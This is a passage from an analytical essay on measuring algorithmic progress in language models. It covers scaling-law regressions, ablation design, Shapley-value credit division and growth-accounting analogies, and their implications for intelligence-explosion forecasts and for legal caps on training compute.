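The constant also makes the gain nearly the same at every scale, at 6.6 for 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 for 10^25. The equation therefore cannot show the strong growth with scale that Gundlach and colleagues found when they let the exponents differ. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents change over time. These predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred version, so the data can't determine whether the exponents change over time.

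Ho and colleagues add that their estimate could be too low if the transformer is also "a convenient vehicle through which to productively channel compute". Suppose, for example, that no language model could productively use more than 10^20 FLOP until an invention in 2018 removed this limit and changed nothing else. Developers who knew about the limit would have stayed below it until 2018 and then trained models with up to 10^23 FLOP. All the models would lie on a single curve of loss against compute, so an analyst would fit a time trend of zero and attribute the whole improvement to larger budgets.

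The fit would detect the invention only if some developers before 2018 had trained models with more than 10^20 FLOP and published the disappointing results, which they would have had little reason to do.

### When developers choose compute to suit their methods

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some have better methods than others, and that developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

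Suppose one developer's methods make each token worth two of a competitor's, and it also trains on ten times as much text. The effective amounts of data differ 20-fold, but an analyst who sees only the tenfold difference in tokens would attribute the whole difference in loss to it. The estimate of β is then 30% too high, and the estimated rate of progress, b/β, is too low. If the developer with better methods instead trains on a tenth as much text as the competitor, the effective amounts differ only fivefold. The estimate of β is then 30% too low, and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

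Whitfill simulated this with the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, setting the true growth in data efficiency to 45% a year. The estimated growth was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that these figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

The direction of the real bias is unclear. If methods that can use more compute also tend to receive more, the correlation is positive and the regression understates progress. Whitfill's one piece of numerical evidence suggests the opposite. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. If selection explained the entire difference, Ho and colleagues would have overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the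 studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He now gives the study's estimate as threefold a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64.

The regression could overstate efficiency gains and still miss enabling contributions. Correcting for differences between developers would not fix this omission, because a purely enabling technique changes which values of N and D a developer can use, not the loss at any given N and D. Whitfill's preferred remedy is an experiment that randomly assigns compute or methods. It could reveal a ceiling if some older methods received more compute than they could use.

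### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Patel and Han avoided the selection problem in their September 2026 experiment by choosing the combinations of methods, data and compute themselves. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include changes in architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The datasets range from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered with the help of a trained classifier.

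They trained combinations of the two at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, trying several model sizes at each budget to find the best. Losses on different training sets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They then compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same score.

At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain, and switching from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain. Changing both at once gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold. Either the two gains overlap, or they are independent and noise in the benchmark scores hides it.

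Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, a benefit that small runs would not reveal. Arithmetic supports the second point. By Chinchilla's rule, a run of 10^19 FLOP trains a model with 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs less than 5 GB of memory, so it does not have to be sharded across chips. One chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second could finish the run in seven hours, which leaves little time for anything to drift.

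The later recipes also include techniques with other benefits. Query-key normalization and z-loss protect long runs and large models from instability, and grouped-query attention saves memory during inference. Because texts were limited to 2,048 tokens and the score was based only on benchmark answers, these techniques had little chance to help. Some instability did occur, however, as the GPT-3 recipe produced gradient spikes on one dataset.

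However, Patel and Han would have found a gain of 3.7 whether model research had great hidden value at scale or none. One way to tell which is true would be to check whether the gain grows between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. But the recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model, did better than GPT-2's at most of the smaller budgets and worse at the largest, which Patel and Han attribute to noise in the benchmarks. Even a clean trend over two orders of magnitude might not reveal a ceiling at 10^23 FLOP.

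A larger experiment of the same design would still leave out the strongest candidates for enabling contributions. GPT-2 is already a transformer with residual connections and layer normalization inside the residual branch. All the recipes share these features, so comparing the recipes can't measure what the features contribute at any scale.

The figure for data has a similar weakness. OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens, and by Chinchilla's rule a run of 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, just above the largest in the experiment, would use all of them. A run of 10^24 FLOP would have to go through the dataset about 200 times. More text therefore also allows larger runs without repetition, but the experiment's runs were slightly too small to show this benefit. On the other hand, Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less than small ones. The ratio of 12 to 3.7 could therefore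 shift in either direction at larger scale.

### Removing one technique at large scale

A study designed to measure enabling contributions would compare the lowest loss a developer can reach with and without a technique, instead of the compute needed for the same loss:

1. Take a complete modern recipe and make a second version without the technique.
2. Train both versions at a series of budgets, each ten times the last, up to the largest affordable.
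3. Retune the learning rate, batch size and model shape for each version at each budget.
4. Keep a record of runs that diverge or do not fit in memory.
5. For each budget, note the lowest loss that any run at or below it achieved.

The table shows what such a study might find for two hypothetical techniques, assuming a scaling exponent of 0.1 and an irreducible loss of 1.8. One technique halves the compute needed for any loss. The other removes a ceiling at 10^22 FLOP.

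| Largest budget (FLOP) | Full recipe | Without the halving technique | Without the ceiling-removing technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.80 | 2.87 | 2.80 |
| 10^22 | 2.43 | 2.48 | 2.43 |
| 10^24 | 2.20 | 2.23 | 2.43 |

Removing the halving technique raises the loss slightly at every compute budget, and the increase shrinks as the loss approaches its floor. Removing the other technique has no effect on the loss up to 10^22 FLOP, but raises it by 0.23 at 10^24 FLOP, where no amount of extra compute can make up the difference.

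Researchers have done roughly this on a small scale. A 2015 study compared plain and residual networks at 18 and 34 layers, and Wortsman and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter transformer without query-key normalization to see whether it would diverge.

Nobody publishes such studies for the largest models, mainly because of the cost. On chips that rent for $2 an hour and sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Testing one technique by training models with and without it, at five learning rates each, would take ten runs and cost $1.4 billion. Half of that would pay for the models without the technique, which the developer expects to be worse or which may never finish training.

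An ablation study needs even more runs when techniques can prevent the same failure. If a recipe contains both query-key normalization and QK-Clip, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both may cause the run to diverge. A thorough study would therefore have to remove techniques in groups, and ten techniques have 1,024 possible combinations.

Companies have part of the necessary data. OpenAI recently published the losses of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve and noted that companies rarely share such data. Enabling contributions affect these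 curves, but so do larger budgets and better data. The curves correspond to the full recipe in the table and don't show the loss for a recipe that lacks one technique.

Companies also measure their algorithmic progress internally. Davidson (2026) guesses how in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, the company calculates that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. Davidson proposes also training a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at the old scale is 2.5 times.

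Davidson asks companies to publish both figures, which would show how much of the measured gain depends on the growth in compute. Neither figure would reveal a ceiling, because both rely on extending the 2025 curve beyond the company's largest run with the 2025 methods. If those methods would have broken down at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would still calculate gains of 3.3 and 2.5.

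## How should credit be divided when ideas and compute need each other?

Even perfect measurements would not settle how much progress came from ideas and how much from compute. Credit is easy to divide when each cause has the same effect regardless of the others, as an efficiency multiplier roughly does. But an enabling idea is useless until developers have enough compute to reach the ceiling it lifts, and compute beyond that ceiling is useless without the idea.

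### One history in six sequences

Suppose that effective compute is

m × min(C, ceiling),

where C is the budget, m is an efficiency multiplier, and min means the smaller of the two numbers. At first, m is 1, and the budget and the ceiling are both 10^20 FLOP. Then three things change. The budget rises to 10^24 FLOP, an enabling idea lifts the ceiling to 10^24, and better methods raise m to 10. Effective compute grows from 10^20 to 10^25, or by five orders of magnitude.

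A natural way to divide the credit is to introduce the changes one at a time and note how much each one adds. The table gives these amounts, in orders of magnitude, for every possible sequence.

| Sequence | Added by the multiplier | Added by the budget | Added by the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, budget, idea | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Multiplier, idea, budget | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Budget, multiplier, idea | 1 | 0 | 4 |
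| Budget, idea, multiplier | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Idea, multiplier, budget | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Idea, budget, multiplier | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The efficiency multiplier adds one order of magnitude regardless of when it is introduced. Neither the compute budget nor the idea adds anything alone, but together they add four orders of magnitude, so whichever of the two comes second seems to deserve credit for all four.

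Crediting whichever change came last would favour ideas in some cases and compute in others, even if each had needed the other equally. In 2015, researchers found that plain 34-layer networks did worse than 18-layer ones, and residual connections then made the extra layers useful, so the idea came second. After 2017, developers already had the transformer and spent years raising their compute budgets, so compute came second.

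### Averaging over the sequences

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, average each factor's contribution over all possible sequences, so there is no need to choose one. In the example, the budget adds four orders of magnitude in three sequences and nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is 2. The idea also gets 2 and the multiplier gets 1. The values always add up to the total, here 5, so the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%.

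These shares depend on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the enabling idea was really two techniques, and the ceiling stays at 10^20 unless developers have both. The four orders of magnitude then require both techniques and the budget, so each of the three gets credit for 4/3 orders of magnitude. The budget's share falls from 40% to 27% because the analyst counted two ideas instead of one.

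The shares also depend on the scale of measurement. If the analyst counts effective FLOP instead of orders of magnitude, the multiplier's share rises from 20% to 30%, and the budget and the idea get 35% each. The shares change because a tenfold gain adds far more FLOP at 10^24 than at 10^20. In practice, the scale may make little difference. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used Shapley values to divide progress in image classification and found similar results on two scales.

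The 2015 experiment with residual networks allows the same calculation with measured numbers, because the researchers trained all four combinations. Compared with the plain 18-layer network, adding layers alone raised the error by 0.60 percentage points, adding residual connections alone lowered it by 0.06, and doing both lowered it by 2.91, so almost all of the improvement came from combining them. Residual connections removed 0.06 points if added first and 3.51 if added second, so their average credit is about 1.8 points. The extra layers, which doubled the compute per image, get the remaining 1.1.

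### What happens when the fitted model has no ceiling

Nobody has trained the missing combinations of methods and compute for large language models, such as a network with the methods of 2012 and the compute of GPT-3. Ho and colleagues used their fitted equation to predict the missing results, then calculated Shapley values for the improvement in perplexity between pairs of models.

| Earlier model | Later model | Credit to larger models and more data | Credit to better algorithms |
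|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 95% | 5% |

They concluded that 60% to 95% of the gains came from scaling up compute, which here means both parameters and data, and 5% to 40% from algorithms. The balance can be very different in other fields. Between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a later residual network, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* attributes 71% of the reduction in error to algorithms and 29% to compute.

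The language result depends on what the equation predicts for models that were never built. Because the equation has no ceiling, it predicts that 2012 methods would have kept improving along a power law up to GPT-3's size. In the worked example, an analyst who saw only runs below the ceiling would choose the simpler formula m × C. That formula attributes four orders of magnitude to the budget and one to the multiplier, or 80% to compute and 20% to ideas. The correct formula gives 40% to compute and 60% to the two kinds of idea combined. The simpler formula credits compute with the whole joint gain because it implies that a run of 10^24 FLOP would have worked just as well before the idea.

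Another problem with the third row of the table is that the preferred equation ignores architecture. It would have divided the credit the same way if the 2018 model had been another LSTM with the same size, data and publication date. The 21% therefore represents two years of average progress and does not measure the transformer's specific contribution. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that scaling and better algorithms arrived together in their data, which makes their effects hard to separate.

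The result overstates the role of compute by an amount that depends on how the older methods would have performed at large scale. If they would have stopped improving, the overstatement could be as large as in the example. If LSTMs would have kept improving, though more slowly than transformers, the overstatement is smaller, but the equation still gives compute some credit for gains that also needed the transformer.

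### Adding up the separate innovations

Gundlach and colleagues took the opposite approach, estimating the gain from each innovation separately and combining the gains at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The trend among notable models implies that much compute for 2023, although the largest runs of the time used far more. They estimated a total gain of about 3,360× over an LSTM.

| Innovation | Gain in 2023 | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
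|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer under Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and other changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total. This percentage shows which innovations produced the gain, but it doesn't divide the credit between them and the compute that made them valuable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, progress over the same period may have amounted to a factor of only 20. The remaining factor of about 170, or 63% of the total on a logarithmic scale, appears only when developers use the new methods with a million times as much compute. That part is a joint gain, like the four orders of magnitude in the example.

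The total is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating the LSTM's curve about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the scaling exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the total. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times their central estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), many small innovations, or errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

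Estimating each innovation's gain separately raises the problem of sequence again. In the study's small models, multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. The study draws an analogy with a Model T engine, which may perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one component from a modern recipe can therefore exaggerate how much that component contributed historically. The study scaled down the constant gains in its total to allow for this.

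### Fast progress by one standard, none by another

The measured speed of progress also depends on which older method is chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers. The design stays the same, but compute increases from model to model in line with the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute among notable models.

The models' efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. An LSTM's loss falls more slowly with compute, so a developer who still used LSTMs would have to increase the compute budget about 6.7-fold a year to keep up with transformers whose budget grows 4.1-fold, which is 1.63 times as much growth. The same models' gain over a dense transformer is always 2-fold, so they show no progress over time by that comparison.

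The exact zero depends on mixture of experts having a constant gain. If the gain instead grows slowly, as newer experiments have found, progress relative to a dense transformer would be roughly 9% to 15% a year. That is still far below 63%, so the choice of reference matters much more than this assumption.

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, finds it "super confusing" to call such growth algorithmic progress. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and changed only their budgets afterwards, their algorithms did not improve after 2018. That is a fair objection to using the 63% as a measure of recent research. But attributing the later gains to compute alone would be incomplete, because the same budgets would have improved LSTMs much less.

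### The same problem in growth accounting

Economists have argued about a similar question since the 1950s. Growth accounting divides a country's economic growth among labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and a remainder called the Solow residual. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital receives 30% of national income while labour receives 70%. Capital then accounts for 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 percentage points of growth, and labour for 0.7 × 1, or 0.7 points. The remaining 1.1 points are the residual, which economists often interpret as technological progress.

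Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, sets out the assumptions behind this calculation. The basic form assumes that technology makes labour and capital more productive in equal proportion, and that each is paid what an extra unit of it produces. When progress favours one input, measured productivity can depend on the path the economy took, much as the division of credit can depend on the sequence of changes. An index that starts at 100 might not return to 100 even if the economy returns to where it began.

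A similar problem arises in explaining American economic growth in the nineteenth century. Standard accounts attribute two-thirds of the growth in output per hour of work from 1855 to 1890 to more capital per hour, compared with about a fifth from 1929 to 1966. Abramovitz (1993), in *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, rejected the conclusion that technology had mattered little in the earlier period. Using the new technology required heavy investment in railways, steam-powered factories and larger cities, so much of its contribution was counted as capital. The contribution of an enabling idea can likewise be counted as compute.

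Abramovitz had some evidence for this view. If Americans had saved more while technology stood still, returns on capital would have fallen, and so would capital's share of national income. Instead, that share rose by 41% between 1800 and 1890. Abramovitz took this as grounds for a presumption, not as proof. A similar test for AI would be whether the return on extra compute held up as budgets grew. Developers kept raising their budgets, which suggests that it did, but they may have been acting on expectations instead of results.

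*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison with the Solow residual directly to AI. Researchers commonly assume that capability is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, and calculate A by dividing capability by compute. This makes algorithmic progress a residual. As an extreme alternative, the paper proposes min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

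These two formulas can give the same capability at every point in the past and still divide the credit differently. Suppose A and T both start at 100 and rise together to 1,000. Both formulas then give a capability of 10,000 at the start and 1,000,000 at the end, and they match at every point in between.

| | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Only algorithms improve | 100,000 | 10,000 |
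| Only compute grows | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Shapley share for algorithms | 50% | 25% |
| Shapley share for compute | 50% | 75% |

The second formula can also make growth in compute look like algorithmic progress. If A stays at 1,000 while compute grows from 100 to 1,000, capability divided by compute rises tenfold with no change in the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the first formula is wrong. "Conclusively" is too strong, because the evidence relies on small LSTMs and long extrapolations, but even the possibility that the formula is wrong makes the residual an unreliable measure of research.

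Ideas and compute also influence each other's growth. A good idea gives companies a reason to buy more compute. In economics, Hulten (1978) reports that technical progress is nearly twice as important a source of growth when it is credited with the extra capital it brings about. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that compute can also influence ideas. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their budgets were growing, and might have found different ones with a fixed supply of compute. Giving either ideas or compute full credit for the growth it prompted in the other would ignore the influence in the opposite direction.

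### Which questions have an answer?

Abramovitz concluded that capital and knowledge "work together to produce joint effects". The economist Richard Nelson went further. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology's *Technology and Growth*, Nelson held that dividing up the credit makes little sense when each input makes the others more valuable. But this doesn't rule out every question about causes. One can still ask what would be lost without one of them, provided the question specifies everything else. The worked example gives definite answers:

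| Question | Loss in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| What would developers with 10^24 FLOP lose without the enabling idea? | 4 |
| What would developers with 10^20 FLOP lose without it? | 0 |
| What would developers who have the idea lose if the budget had stayed at 10^20 FLOP? | 4 |
| What would any of these developers lose without the multiplier? | 1 |

These losses can't be read as shares of the credit because they add up to more than the total gain. Removing the idea, the budget growth or the multiplier from the final situation lowers effective compute by four, four and one orders of magnitude, respectively. The sum is nine, but effective compute grew by only five, because the joint gain is counted in both the loss from removing the idea and the loss from removing the budget growth. The claims that progress would have been 10,000 times smaller without an idea and 10,000 times smaller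 without the growth in compute can therefore both be true.

The answer also changes if developers have a substitute. If the substitute needs three times the compute, losing the original idea is equivalent to losing about half an order of magnitude of compute, instead of four orders of magnitude. We could therefore measure the transformer's contribution in principle by comparing it with a specific alternative, such as the LSTMs of 2017, though nobody has run the experiments at large scale.

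By contrast, the share of progress due to the transformer or to compute as such has no true value, so better data can't help us find it. The Shapley value is one way to calculate a share, and it may be a reasonable rule if somebody has to divide a prize, but another rule could fit the same facts equally well.

The share of past progress credited to ideas or compute does not show what would help next. A developer with a budget of 10^22 FLOP and a ceiling of 10^24 would gain an order of magnitude from ten times the compute and nothing from a higher ceiling. If both were at 10^24, raising only one would not help.

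## What does the distinction change for forecasts and for limits on compute?

Two debates depend on what happens when ideas keep improving but compute does not: whether automated research could speed up AI progress on a fixed stock of chips, and whether a legal limit on the size of training runs would remain effective. In both cases, an efficiency multiplier keeps its full value, but an enabling contribution helps only if it removes a limit that developers have already reached.

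### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

If AI systems took over AI research, better software would provide more and better automated researchers, which would improve the software further. Researchers call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it keeps accelerating without new chips.

The outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort. If doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

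Analysts estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. But training compute was also growing quickly in those years, and part of the efficiency growth came from scale-dependent methods becoming more valuable as compute grew. That part would be missing on a fixed stock of chips.

Forethought illustrates the difference with figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or about 3.5-fold a year. If every run had used 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, which accounts for a factor of between 28 and 91 by Forethought's figures for neighbouring scales. Everything else contributes a factor of 2 to 6 over eight years, or at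 most 24% a year. The 155-fold figure is also the safer estimate, because it needs much less extrapolation from small LSTMs.

### How the measured rate changes the forecast

Cunningham and colleagues roughly test whether acceleration could sustain itself today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. Acceleration would then sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research about 15% more productive. They calculate a gain of about 9% per point from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup, and they consider that 9% an overestimate.

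The table repeats their calculation with other rates of efficiency growth, and still assumes that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Origin of the figure | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 0.37 | Over 40% |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 0.83 | About 20% |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.0 | About 15% |
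| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.1 | About 7% |

The estimated 9% is enough only in the last row, so the result depends on which growth rate is right. None of the rates quite fits a fixed stock of chips. The 2.5-fold rate includes the benefit of growing compute, the 1.5-fold rate describes runs far smaller than today's, and the 10-fold rate includes better data and training after the main run.

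The 10-fold guess comes from Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, who gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho points out that faster software progress makes an explosion look more likely, but that existing models of an explosion ignore how much of the measured progress came from larger training runs. On balance, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before but doesn't rule it out.

The newest model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion to occur. The central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion occurs in 49% of all simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85%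 of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out bottlenecks in training compute and in compute for experiments, so the 49% can't be used to answer the objection about scale. But a return of 1.07 is only slightly above 1, the level below which progress slows down. If growing compute accounted for just a tenth of the past growth rate in efficiency, removing that part would lower the return to 0.96.

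### Why the past may be a poor guide

One reply is that growing budgets may have steered researchers towards methods for large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people or AI systems facing a long-term limit on compute might keep developing methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much such a search would yield. Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, because researchers would otherwise have found them already.

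Forethought argues that if each scale has its own stock of useful methods, progress at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence of how much remains to be found at 10^26, where researchers have had less time to look. A larger stock of chips might allow runs of 10^32 FLOP and make possible gains that nobody has seen. Scale dependence therefore lowers the estimate of past progress at fixed compute, but also makes that estimate a weaker guide to the future.

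Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may depend on scale. A model has to solve some of the problems by chance before training can reinforce what worked, so the method does little for a weak model. Forethought thinks this dependence is likely but finds no conclusive evidence for it.

A company with a fixed stock of chips can also increase the size of its largest training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A company in that position could make its final runs up to ten times as large without buying more chips, and so benefit from methods that need the extra scale, but it would have to give up its experiments.

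Experiments may be a separate bottleneck. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They write that, on the limited data available, an explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Experiments might need more compute partly because the benefits of enabling contributions often don't show up in small runs. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem of ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." However, Wortsman and colleagues used small runs to predict when a larger transformer would diverge, which shows that small runs can sometimes reveal what a large one needs.

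The objection about scale is weakest if most recent progress came from better data. Ho thinks data is a better explanation than scale for why models kept improving over the year before February 2026, when training compute grew little. But better data can depend on compute too. For example, a small model can learn from a larger one's output using little compute, but somebody has to train the larger model first.

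### Would a cap on training runs hold?

A legal cap also holds compute fixed. One proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict AI research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year.

At that rate, a run at the cap would match what 10^26 FLOP achieves with today's methods after about four years. This would take eleven years at 1.5-fold a year and just over one year at 60-fold, the top of the range of published estimates given in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Forethought therefore argues that if most gains have depended on scale, a hard cap would work better than the threefold figure suggests, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

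The same reasoning counts against slowing research while compute keeps growing. Forethought discusses the AI 2040 proposal, in which the largest runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. In the earlier example of a better exponent, the gain measured from the new method's budget grows as C^0.25, so it would increase about 32-fold over that range. Researchers would find such a method hard to overlook. Forethought gives the example of a badly built transformer, which might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but would still be obviously better.

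Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware may slow the improvement of language models but cannot stop it, and they expect researchers with frozen compute to concentrate on methods that help at any scale. Their small experiments show gains from such methods. But the largest combined gain, 3.5-fold, equals little more than one year of progress at the threefold annual rate, so it doesn't show how long progress could continue.

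Their other main example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained despite American export controls. It took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. But Josephson observes that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale. DeepSeek had weaker chips, but no law limited how much compute it could use in a run. The example is therefore better evidence about export controls than about a cap on training compute.

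### What 36 innovations cost to develop

A cap might also stop researchers from finding new methods. Barnett estimated this effect from the catalogue of 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all for pretraining, the main stage of training. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in all the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined peak speed of the chips, counting an H100 as roughly 1,000 trillion FLOP per second.

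| Innovation | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Grouped-query attention | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2,200 |
| ZeRO | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Tensor parallelism | 7.0 × 10^22 | 64,000 |
| Chinchilla's scaling law | 1.1 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 1.2 × 10^23 | Unknown |
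| Multi-token prediction | 3.9 × 10^23 | Unknown |

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under strict compute limits. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

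The two limits would have blocked different work, however. For example, ZeRO's inventors had to show that sharding saves memory and keeps many chips busy. That takes only a few training steps but a lot of hardware, in this case the equivalent of 50 H100s. They did not need to train a model to completion, because sharding leaves the mathematics of training unchanged. In all, 9 of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations.

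Barnett gives hardware figures for 23 innovations. Nine used more than eight H100s' worth of hardware, and seven of those nine were methods for distributed training. A hardware limit at that level would therefore have mainly blocked contributions that enable large runs. A limit on the number of operations would have allowed most of these but blocked scaling-law studies, several kinds of low-precision training and DeepSeek's architectural work.

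### Finding an idea and confirming it at scale

The catalogue mostly measures the compute used for the first paper on each idea. Barnett notes that confirming an idea at scale often takes much more compute, usually in later work that the estimates leave out. The transformer's inventors used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but they could not have learned from those experiments how large its advantage would be at 10^24 FLOP. Under a compute cap, researchers could still have invented the transformer and used it in small runs without ever learning how large its advantage would be at that scale.

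Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. The half that a strict cap would have allowed includes the transformer, which accounts for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. Some of the innovations it would have blocked would have helped little under the cap. For example, Chinchilla's rule took about 10^23 FLOP to discover, but it cuts the compute needed for a run of 10^20 FLOP by a factor of only about 1.2. So Barnett's finding is compatible with Forethought's argument, because researchers under a cap would keep finding ideas but would gain less from those that depend on scale.

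Other omissions bias the estimates in different directions. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, so researchers used more compute than the catalogue shows. But they also had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. With less, they might have run smaller tests, stopped unpromising ones earlier or looked for different ideas.

Innovations are also taking more compute. Among those that used a non-negligible amount, compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the 1.3-fold yearly growth in compute per dollar. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research, although they would be far too high to have affected most of the 36 innovations.

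Enabling contributions can also undermine a cap directly. *The Closing Window* proposes that governments monitor every cluster of chips above a certain size. If developers learned to train one model across many small, unmonitored clusters, they could exceed the cap unnoticed. Like other methods of distributed training, such a technique would not show up in yearly efficiency figures. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their permitted size, and restricting research on distributed training as well as research that increases general capabilities. Forethought's argument weakens the case for restricting research on efficiency but doesn't affect the case for restricting research on distributed training.

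### Large and small developers

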